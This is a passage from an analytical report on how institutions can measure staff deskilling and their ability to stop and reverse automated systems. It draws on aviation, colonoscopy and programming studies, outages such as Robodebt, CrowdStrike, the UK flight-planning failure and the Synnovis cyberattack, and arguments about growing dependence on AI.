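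The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times heavier than the first officers' A320, so practice isn't the only possible explanation. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that the licensing limits are the same for both aircraft. They also cite Ebbatson's earlier finding that recent hand-flying mattered more than pilots' total career hours.

Total experience is therefore a poor measure of current skill, and the more experienced pilots in this comparison did worse. Recent flying hours can also mislead. Casner's pilots flew 623 hours in a year, but most of them never flew with all the aids off. To know how much practice its pilots get, an airline should record the minutes they fly by hand and which aids are on at the time. Pilots' ratings of their own skill are not a substitute, since another study cited by Haslbeck and colleagues found that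 pilots rated themselves above their performance in the simulator.

Haslbeck and colleagues cite two crashes as prominent signs of weak manual flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. In 2013, the crew of Asiana flight 214 let the aircraft get too slow on the approach to San Francisco, unaware that the autothrottle was no longer maintaining its speed. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

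In both cases the crew failed to understand what the aircraft was doing, which is closer to the weakness Casner found than to poor manual flying. The false airspeed readings in Casner's simulator resemble those on the Air France flight. But fatal crashes have too many causes to serve as an indicator, and they are so rare that an airline whose pilots were losing their skills could go decades without one.

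Aviation rules mostly require practice and periodic tests. A 1971 experiment found that after four months without flying, pilots kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. US rules reflect this. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can fly in visual conditions without passengers after a break of almost two years, but can fly on instruments only if the break was no longer than six months.

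These limits were set to deal with pilots who stop flying, but an airline pilot who uses autopilot still flies every week. US airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and since 2019 airlines have also had to train them in simulators to handle stalls, unreliable airspeed and hand-flown arrivals. Neither rule sets a minimum time for hand-flying on ordinary flights. Simulator sessions help only with the skills they include. All the pilots in the Munich study had four sessions a year, but the captains' two most recent sessions had focused more on operational decisions, and the first officers' more on manual flying.

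### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medicine offers a more direct comparison, because some clinics have recorded what the same doctors found before and after the clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one, and endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

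Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

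This study has the baseline that Casner's lacked, but a before-and-after design can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat in age and sex. Adjusting for this made little difference to the result, but the adjustment couldn't account for differences that the clinics didn't record.

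The examinations with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials usually find that this kind of AI raises detection. The doctors may have lost so much skill in three months that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have lowered detection for everyone. The drop could also be chance.

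The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, as would happen if some of them had unusually high rates by chance in the three months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for randomised trials.

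A comparison with similar centres that had no AI would have helped. If their detection rate had also fallen by four points over the same winter, AI could explain only about two points of the six-point drop in the Polish study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study counted the colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with the adenoma rate.

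| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss or gain in unaided skill. The inexperienced ones found more polyps while they had the AI but, after adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, kept almost none of that gain when the AI was removed. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after using AI could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, so a modest loss is possible. The result for the inexperienced group is weaker because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

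The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian study removed it altogether. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use can leave doctors less motivated and less focused without it. The difference between the studies might therefore matter, because a doctor who expects to have the AI back the next day may look less carefully, which would lower the detection rate without any loss of ability. Neither study tested whether this happened.

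A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also evidence against deskilling. According to an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, three years of data from one centre showed no decline in unaided detection, and the doctors who started with high detection rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason for clinics to keep measuring unaided detection, but the larger Norwegian study makes it less likely that AI caused the whole six-point drop.

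### Programmers learning with AI

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their jobs before the automation arrived or without relying on it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill at all if AI helps from the start. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code, and the rest worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

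The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The scores differed most on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The group without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these alone probably taught them to debug.

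Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant very differently. The four who had it write everything scored 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been stronger programmers. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would know a month later.

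Later experiments with similar designs have had mixed results. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three programming exercises, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but recalled less about it afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later the recall scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group remembered less because they had learned less during the exercises.

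In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), by contrast, people who read code with AI help scored about the same on a comprehension quiz as people who read it without help, averaging 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, but that gap could be due to chance. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

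The difference may come from the participants' goals. Shen and Tamkin encouraged programmers to work as fast as possible, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave everyone the same 35 minutes. Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without it.

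People in these studies chose how to use the AI, so the best evidence that its design matters comes from a trial that Fan describes, in which Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary chatbot improved students' results on maths practice by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. An employer that wants recruits to learn could therefore change how the assistant responds instead of taking it away.

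### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An office's average unaided score can fall because its staff lose skill or because people who never developed the skill replace those who had it. Suppose a benefits office has 20 officers who learned to decide cases before the software arrived, and each gets 90% right unaided. About a tenth of them leave each year, and their replacements, who have always worked with the software, get 60% right unaided. After five years the office has 12 of the original officers and eight newer ones, and the average has fallen to 78% even though no officer has lost any skill.

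This office needs to teach its newer officers to do the job unaided. Refresher training would do little, because the newer officers never learned how and the experienced ones don't need it. To tell whether people have lost a skill or never learned it, an office should report unaided scores separately for people who learned the job before the software and people who learned with it.

The effect of using AI on people's later unaided work can also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn from a draft because they can judge which parts are good.

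Over the long run, never learning a skill seems a more serious problem for an institution's control than losing it. A rusty pilot may recover with practice, which an airline can schedule. But if a whole generation of officers never learns to decide cases, the office eventually runs out of people who could teach the next one. The problem can stay hidden for years because experienced staff still catch the mistakes. The next section covers the separate question of whether an institution has enough skilled people to keep running without the system.

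Supervising AI also depends more on judgement than on manual skill. Supervisors have to know what the system should be doing, notice when it does something else, and work out why. Casner's pilots were weakest at these tasks, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind on debugging. Shen and Tamkin focused their quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because they considered these the most important skills for overseeing code that AI writes. Manual skill matters more when someone may have to take over at short notice, as pilots do.

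Even a skilled person can't always take over at once. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel, however skilled they are. A benefits officer who suddenly inherits 500 half-finished cases would have the same difficulty.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

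Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people regret that clerks no longer add up columns of figures by hand, and practising an obsolete task takes time away from something more useful. Anthropic similarly predicts in its summary that remembering the exact syntax of functions will matter less in programming as AI tools spread.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. A skill matters for control if people need it to check the system or to take over from it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check a calculator by estimating how large the answer should be. But when Casner's pilots navigated by radio beacon, a method that may look equally outdated, many couldn't keep track of their position without a map display. They would need that ability if the display were wrong.

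To apply this criterion, an institution can list the faults that people have caught in the system and the failures it has planned for, then ask what someone needs to know to notice or handle each one. A benefits office might find that officers caught most errors because they knew what a typical payslip looks like, and none because they had memorised the payment tables. It could then stop teaching the tables. The list will miss faults that nobody has seen yet, which is a reason to also keep some general knowledge of how the work is done.

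Learners can also delegate the harder work that might have taught them the skills worth keeping. Fan cites a study of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, in which students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), which teachers usually regard as advanced skills. These figures cover what students asked for, not what they failed to learn, but they give some reason to doubt that judgement will survive while routine skills fade.

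The criterion also has limits when a computer considers more factors than a person can and decides faster, because no amount of practice will let the person check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge argued that the operator can then only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Training people to take over when they could never do so in time would give a false sense of control.

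### Withdrawing the system to test staff

Once an office knows which skills it needs, it can test them on a sample of closed cases with the software switched off. Experienced staff first agree on the right answers, as they would for a seeded-error test. Officers then decide each case from the original evidence, without seeing a recommendation. This measures something different from the catch rate, because an officer who can spot a flaw in a finished decision may not be able to reach a sound decision alone.

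The test set should include hard cases. If the software fails on unusual applications, staff will have to decide those, and a test of routine files would overstate how well they would cope. If officers used to decide 90% of such cases correctly, the office would need about 200 decisions in each round of tests to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 80%. With 20 officers, each would decide ten cases, which would take about five hours at half an hour per case.

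The way the office withdraws the software can affect the result. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar and then three more without it, while 318 others solved all 14 alone. The people working alone also had a sidebar, which showed them solutions they had already seen. If only the AI group had lost a sidebar, the sudden change might have unsettled them and made their skills look worse than they were. For the same reason, an office should give staff a usable form and the reference material they would have in a real outage.

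Warning people about the test also changes what it measures. With a week's notice, officers can revise and will try hard, so their scores show what they are capable of. Without notice, their scores are closer to how they would perform in a real failure. If officers do well with notice and badly without it, the problem is more likely to be attention or rustiness than lost knowledge. Testing both ways would have helped to distinguish these explanations in the Polish clinics.

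An office that already uses the software may have no baseline for its current staff, but it can create one for recruits by having them reach a set standard unaided before they get access, then testing them again each year. Giving recruits access at different, randomly assigned times would also provide the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lacked.

Each test also gives staff some practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to maintain their skills, and regular days without the software could do the same for caseworkers. The office should test different caseworkers each time. If it always tests the same few, only they will stay in practice, and their scores will make the whole office look more skilled than it is.

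## Measuring whether an automated process can be stopped and undone

An institution can do without its software if its staff can do the work unaided, but how easily depends on what it wants to reverse. It might want to undo one decision, such as a refused claim, switch off the whole process that refuses claims, or reverse an arrangement fixed by contracts, budgets and laws. An institution can be good at one of these and bad at the others. For example, an Australian tribunal repeatedly rejected the method that the automated Robodebt scheme used to calculate people's debts, but the government kept using it for years.

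### Undoing one decision

The usual measures are the appeal success rate (the share of appeals that change the decision) and the time to remedy (how long people wait to get what they should have had). Both can look good even when most errors go uncorrected.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 200 people a month. Twenty of them appeal and 16 win. The success rate among these appeals is 80%, but the office has corrected only 8% of its wrongful refusals:

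$$\text{share of errors remedied} = \text{share of wronged people who appeal} \times \text{share of those who win}$$

If only 5% of people appeal, as Cigna expected, even a perfect appeals process would correct only 5% of the errors. To calculate what share of errors is corrected, the office also needs the total number of wrongful refusals, which it can estimate from its random checks.

Counting only finished appeals can understate the time to remedy. Suppose 100 people appeal on 1 January. By the end of March, 60 have an answer, after an average of 40 days, and the other 40 are still waiting. The office would report an average of 40 days, although 40 people have already waited almost 90. A better measure is the share of people who received their money within 30, 60 and 90 days, counting from the original refusal instead of the appeal.

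A successful appeal can also reveal a fault that affects other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions of this kind. An office could record how often a successful appeal leads it to look for similar cases, because if it never looks, each affected person has to discover and appeal the same error separately.

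### Reversal time and permanent harm

For a whole process, the main measure is reversal time, which has three parts:

$$T_{\text{reversal}} = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{stopping}} + T_{\text{restoration}}$$

The clock starts when the process first does harm, which may be long before anyone notices. The institution has enough control to prevent lasting damage only if

$$T_{\text{reversal}} < T_{\text{permanent}}$$

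where $T_{\text{permanent}}$ is the time in which the harm becomes permanent.

Suppose an office's software starts wrongly cutting off payments. Staff notice after 21 days, stop the software two days later and repay everyone within another 12 days, so the reversal time is 35 days. A tenant who would lose their home after eight weeks without money is repaid in time, but someone who can't afford their medicine after one week is not. An average wouldn't show this difference, so the office should estimate what share of people could wait 35 days without permanent harm. For the others, it needs either a faster reversal or a check before the decision takes effect. Only a check beforehand protects against harm that is immediately permanent, which a later section covers for AI agents.

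Dividing reversal time into its parts shows where the delay is. The security company CrowdStrike stopped a faulty process quickly in July 2024, but its customers took much longer to recover. It sent Windows computers an update with 21 data fields where its software expected 20, and the computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but didn't repair those that had already crashed. At first people had to repair these manually, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later. About 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and 99% by 29 July, almost 11 days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to a full recovery of the computers, though not necessarily of the businesses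 that used them.

Stopping the update sooner would have helped, and so would releasing it more slowly. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of computers and waited two hours, it could have found the fault before the other 99% received it. The company has since introduced a staged rollout for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them.

When Britain's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, it took about 20 seconds to detect the problem and stop. The system reads each flight plan to work out where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace. The route of one flight from Los Angeles to Paris involved two places with the code DVL, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software used the American one as the exit point, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software then shut itself down to keep bad data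 from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same flight plan and also shut down.

Restoring the system took hours, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that much of the delay came from the order in which the operator asked people for help. An engineer on call at home could not fix the fault remotely and took an hour and a half to arrive. The operator waited over three hours to ask a more specialised engineer and over four to contact the manufacturer. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same flight plan and shut down again. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. It might have needed longer if the operator had called at once, because the engineers' earlier work had ruled out several causes.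 Still, an institution that measures only the total recovery time could spend money on better fault detection when it needs to ask for help sooner.

### Robodebt took four years to stop

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a system called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights of the period under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give them an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits. If a person couldn't explain the difference, the government recorded a debt. It could then take the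 money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry from Australia's financial regulator, the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach concluded that its lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if it hadn't been in March 2015. But the government continued the scheme until November 2019, despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The delay therefore seems to have come mainly from the choices of ministers and officials, rather than from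 difficulty in detecting the problem or switching off the software.

Restoration took even longer. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that by the first settlement, in June 2021, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had taken. It agreed to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. New evidence from the Royal Commission later supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the total cost to the government was more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had collected.

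| | Time from start to stop | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| UK flight planning | 20 seconds | Flight restrictions lifted the same day |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | 99% of computers online after almost 11 days |
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | 94% of money refunded within 6 years |

Refunds can't undo all the harm Robodebt caused. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim. The new settlement includes relatives and others who suffered psychiatric illness because of such a death. The scheme failed the test above for these people long before the government stopped it, and a measure based on the share of money repaid would miss this.

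### Fallback coverage

Switching off a process can also cause harm, because people still need the service. Fallback coverage measures how much of that service staff could still provide:

$$F = \frac{\text{staff who pass an unaided test} \times \text{cases each can handle per day}}{\text{normal cases per day}}$$

Suppose an office normally receives 2,000 cases a day. It has 40 caseworkers, but only 12 pass a test of whether they can decide cases unaided. Each of the 12 can decide 25 cases a day, so together they can decide 300, and fallback coverage is 15%. Counting all 40 caseworkers at the same rate would have given 50%. If three of the 12 are on leave when the software fails, coverage falls to about 11%.

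Manual capacity depends on more than staff numbers. Britain's air traffic operator had seven terminals at its Swanwick centre for entering flight data manually. Its Prestwick centre had terminals too, but nobody there was trained to enter full flight plans. The Civil Aviation Authority's review puts manual capacity at about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. That gives a fallback coverage of about 7.5%. An institution should therefore calculate how many cases its staff, equipment and access to records would each allow, and use the lowest number.

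Coverage also affects how long the disruption lasts after the software returns. With 15% coverage, the office in the example falls 1,700 cases behind each day, or 8,500 in a five-day outage. If the restored system can handle 2,200 cases a day, it can clear only 200 old cases a day on top of the 2,000 new ones. Clearing the backlog would take almost 43 working days.

Low coverage can still be enough for the cases that matter most. If 200 of the 2,000 daily cases are urgent and staff can identify them, 12 caseworkers could decide all of them. The British operator similarly used its manual capacity mainly to update data on aircraft already in the air, while restrictions kept others on the ground. The limit for all UK airspace fell from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 30 at 13:00. The review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but the disruption affected over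 700,000 passengers and others.

The operator estimated that replacing 80% of the system's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The review puts the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff could have prevented that entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The operator also argued that so much manual entry would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The review panel accepted that this level of fallback was not justified, but asked the operator to look for smaller improvements.

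This seems a reasonable decision, so 100% fallback coverage is usually the wrong target. An institution should first decide which cases can't wait and how long an outage could last, then maintain enough coverage to handle those cases for that long.

### Outages as natural experiments

Unplanned outages show how much work people can do without their usual systems. They are imperfect tests of dependence on AI because an attack or a computer crash may also disable email, records and other tools that people would still have if they switched off only the AI.

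On 3 June 2024, criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, which provides blood tests and other pathology services to hospitals and doctors in south-east London. Pathology in Practice's *Cyberattack update from Synnovis* quotes the company as saying that the attack affected almost all its IT systems and the analysers' ability to identify samples, and that many processes had to go back to paper. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) records the aftermath.

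| Week | Testing capacity, share of normal | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital outpatient appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 | 1,300 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 1–7 July | 54% | 100 | 1,286 |

Only the first figure approximates fallback coverage, because the later ones also reflect help from other laboratories and new software that Synnovis installed as it recovered. Capacity reached 67% by 1 August, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). NHS England put it at around 85% two weeks later, more than ten weeks after the attack.

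Capacity rose more than fivefold in the first month, and postponed procedures fell sharply. But more outpatient appointments were postponed in every later week than in the first, probably because hospitals gave priority to operations. In the first week, the health service reserved half of the remaining capacity for patients at two large hospital trusts. Family doctors had much less. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* quotes an email in which Synnovis told family doctors it could process up to 400 of their samples a day, or 4% of the normal figure of about 10,000. An institution that reports only one average for fallback coverage may therefore hide which people would go without service.

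Three Ukrainian electricity companies had to return automated work to people in December 2015. Attackers took control of the companies' systems remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. CCDCOE's legal database entry *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* reports that the attackers had also infected the firmware of control equipment. Workers had to restore the substations on site and switch the control centre from automatic to manual mode. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts the longest outages at six hours.

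Customers got their electricity back in six hours, a short time for a grid that had lost remote control, but the companies took much longer to return to normal. The US government's report on the attack, in the National Security Archive, describes all the affected companies as still running "under constrained operations" about two months after the attack. E-ISAC, a US electricity-industry security centre, and SANS, a training organisation, date that report to 25 February 2016. Restoration time therefore depends on whether "an acceptable state" means that customers have power or that the companies have all their usual controls.

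### Written plans and drills

Most large institutions have a written plan for what staff would do if a system failed. The plan is weak evidence that staff could carry it out, because every step depends on assumptions that may be untested, such as who will be on duty and whether their passwords will work.

When a system at Britain's air traffic operator failed on a public holiday, a contingency arrangement kept flights safe, but the engineer who could fully restart the system was at home. The operator could not readily verify that engineer's login details, partly because of the system's design. Nobody had clear documentation of how the connected systems fitted together, and no single manager was in charge of the incident. A plan that listed the engineer, the login and the backup system would have looked complete despite these problems.

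An unannounced drill is stronger evidence than an announced one because it tests the people and equipment that happen to be available. If managers know the date, they can put their best staff on duty and check the passwords the day before. Even a good result applies only to similar conditions, so an office that copes with a two-hour drill in March may not cope with a two-week stoppage in December.

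Governments have started to recommend this kind of practice for essential services. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, and its international partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disconnect their most important control systems from all other networks. They warn that disconnecting will probably force staff to use manual processes, and that operators must consider how to work this way for an extended period. They also advise operators to set a target for how much service their most critical customers need, such as a number of megawatts, which amounts to a minimum level of coverage.

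The American part of the same initiative gives a more specific timeframe. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants operators to plan for weeks or months in isolation and to rehearse replacing components or switching to manual operation. The guidance is voluntary, and it is meant to protect services from cyberattacks, not to preserve human control over AI. A CISA official quoted in HSToday's *CISA Releases Joint Guidance to Isolate Operational Technology and Enabling Systems* says that services could continue through either manual or alternative control systems. An operator could therefore follow the advice by installing a second automated system, even if no one on its staff could run the service manually. A second system would help if hardware failed, but it could also fail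 for the same reason as the first, as the backup to the British flight-planning system did.

The Australian guidance recommends testing all vital systems periodically, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies between them. For example, a control system may need a company-wide login service or a time signal from the internet. But a full test on live cases could hurt people. The benefits office could begin by switching off the software for a tenth of its cases on a quiet morning, excluding urgent claims, and expand the drill once staff have fixed the problems they find. Before relying on the result, the office should run at least one drill with the software and everything connected to it switched off.

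In each drill, the office should record how long staff take to decide the first case, how many cases they decide per hour, and how many they get wrong. It should compare the hourly rate with the assumed 25 cases a day. If tired staff are deciding only 15 a day by the third day, fallback coverage is 9% instead of 15%.

A drill should also test the decision to stop. The office could give a duty manager realistic evidence of a fault, without at first saying it is an exercise, and time how long the manager takes to order a shutdown. This would also show whether the manager knows who has the authority to order one. Such a drill would have been a poor predictor of the Robodebt delay, because no exercise can reproduce a minister's reluctance to admit that a flagship policy is unlawful.

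### Taking back an arrangement

An office that can run without its software for a week may still be unable to run without it permanently. Moon and Boudreaux point out that an organisation can restore human decision-making only if it has kept the expertise, institutional knowledge and structures for deliberation that people would need.

An institution can measure how much notice it must give a supplier, how long a replacement would take and what the change would cost. Suppose the benefits office must give 12 months' notice and would need four months to move its records. Deciding all 2,000 daily cases by hand would take 80 qualified caseworkers, and the office has 12, so it would have to hire and train 68 more. If that takes two years, the office needs two years to leave the supplier, even though the notice period is only one. At £40,000 a year each, the new caseworkers' salaries would cost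 about £5.4 million over those two years.

The office should also check how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing. If the supplier can withdraw with three months' notice but the office needs two years to replace it, the office has little bargaining power over price or changes to the software. It could improve its position by negotiating a longer notice period, keeping copies of its records in a format others can use, or training more caseworkers.

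Changing laws and budgets also takes time, as the long wait for a review route in Australian aged care shows. An institution can list every approval it would need to change an automated process, from a manager's signature to an act of parliament, and estimate how long each would take. If officials have already spent the money the software saved on salaries, the list should include whoever would have to approve funding to hire people again.

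### Whether dependence reinforces itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that dependence on AI may grow until removing it is no longer practical. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to push managers into relying on AI. As AI speeds up operations, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, essential services and markets can't separate from AI "without risking collapse", and people have lost the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to a society's reliance on its power grid, which it can't switch off without immense harm.

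This could happen even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose the software lowers the cost of decisions so much that the government creates new payments, and demand doubles to 4,000 cases a day. The office's fallback coverage would drop from 15% to 7.5%, because the same 12 caseworkers would face twice the demand. Switching off the software would leave 3,700 people a day without a decision instead of 1,700, so managers would have a stronger reason to keep it running. They would also have less reason to pay for manual training, since it would barely reduce the harm.

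The British flight-planning failure fits part of this argument. Manual work could replace less than a tenth of the system's capacity, and a review panel agreed that restoring most of it would cost too much. Each step towards that position may have been sensible, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. But the operator had not lost control of the software, even though it was highly dependent on it. It stopped the system in seconds, kept aircraft safe and restored the service the same day.

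Synnovis also depended heavily on its systems, and it recovered using new software and other laboratories as well as manual work. If those laboratories had shared the same systems, they might have failed too. The Ukrainian companies are stronger evidence that automation can leave manual control possible, since their workers restored power within hours. Robodebt fits the argument least well, because the government eventually ended the scheme and returned most of the money, and the main obstacle was that those in charge would not stop it.

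Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is about future AI that manages whole departments and supply chains, and these cases don't refute it because the systems here all did fairly narrow tasks that people already understood. The organisations also restored their automation after the outages, so the outages tested whether people could manage temporarily, not whether an institution could give up its software for good. Cases that end in recovery are also easier to find than cases where an institution never tried to reverse its automation because doing so would have cost too much.

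An institution could test whether its dependence is growing by repeating the same drill each year and recalculating its exit time and cost, since a single outage can't show change over time. If coverage of urgent cases falls from 100% to 60% to 30% while the exit time rises from two years to four, dependence is growing. To find out whether the dependence is reinforcing itself, the institution would also need to record why managers rejected proposals to train more staff or change supplier. If they increasingly reject them because too much already depends on the software, dependence is reinforcing itself in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe. If the institution can still raise coverage when it decides to pay for it, the process remains reversible, though reversing it may cost more each year.

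## What finance shows about speed and dependence on suppliers

The systems in the previous section did their damage over hours, weeks or years, but trading software can ruin a firm before an on-call engineer reaches the office. Finance automated early, so regulators have had decades to work on this problem. Trading firms and exchanges keep time-stamped records of orders, so investigators can reconstruct a failure second by second. Supervisors also regularly ask banks what AI they use and who supplies it.

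### The share of trading done by algorithms

In algorithmic trading, software decides at least some details of an order, such as its timing, price or size. High-frequency trading is a kind of algorithmic trading in which firms send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Published estimates cover one or the other and differ a lot between markets.

| Market | What the estimate counts | Share | Date |
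|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | High-frequency trading, by volume | 50% or more | 2010 |
| European shares | High-frequency trading, by value | 24% or 43% | 2013 |
| US currency futures | Trades with an automated order on at least one side | Almost 80% | 2012–14 |
| US metals and energy futures | The same | About half | 2012–14 |
| Currencies for immediate delivery, worldwide | Algorithms that carry out a customer's order | 10–20% | 2020 |

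The figure for American shares comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which quoted other people's estimates. Economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, used a marker on each futures order that shows whether a person or a program entered it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, based its currency estimate largely on what market participants told it.

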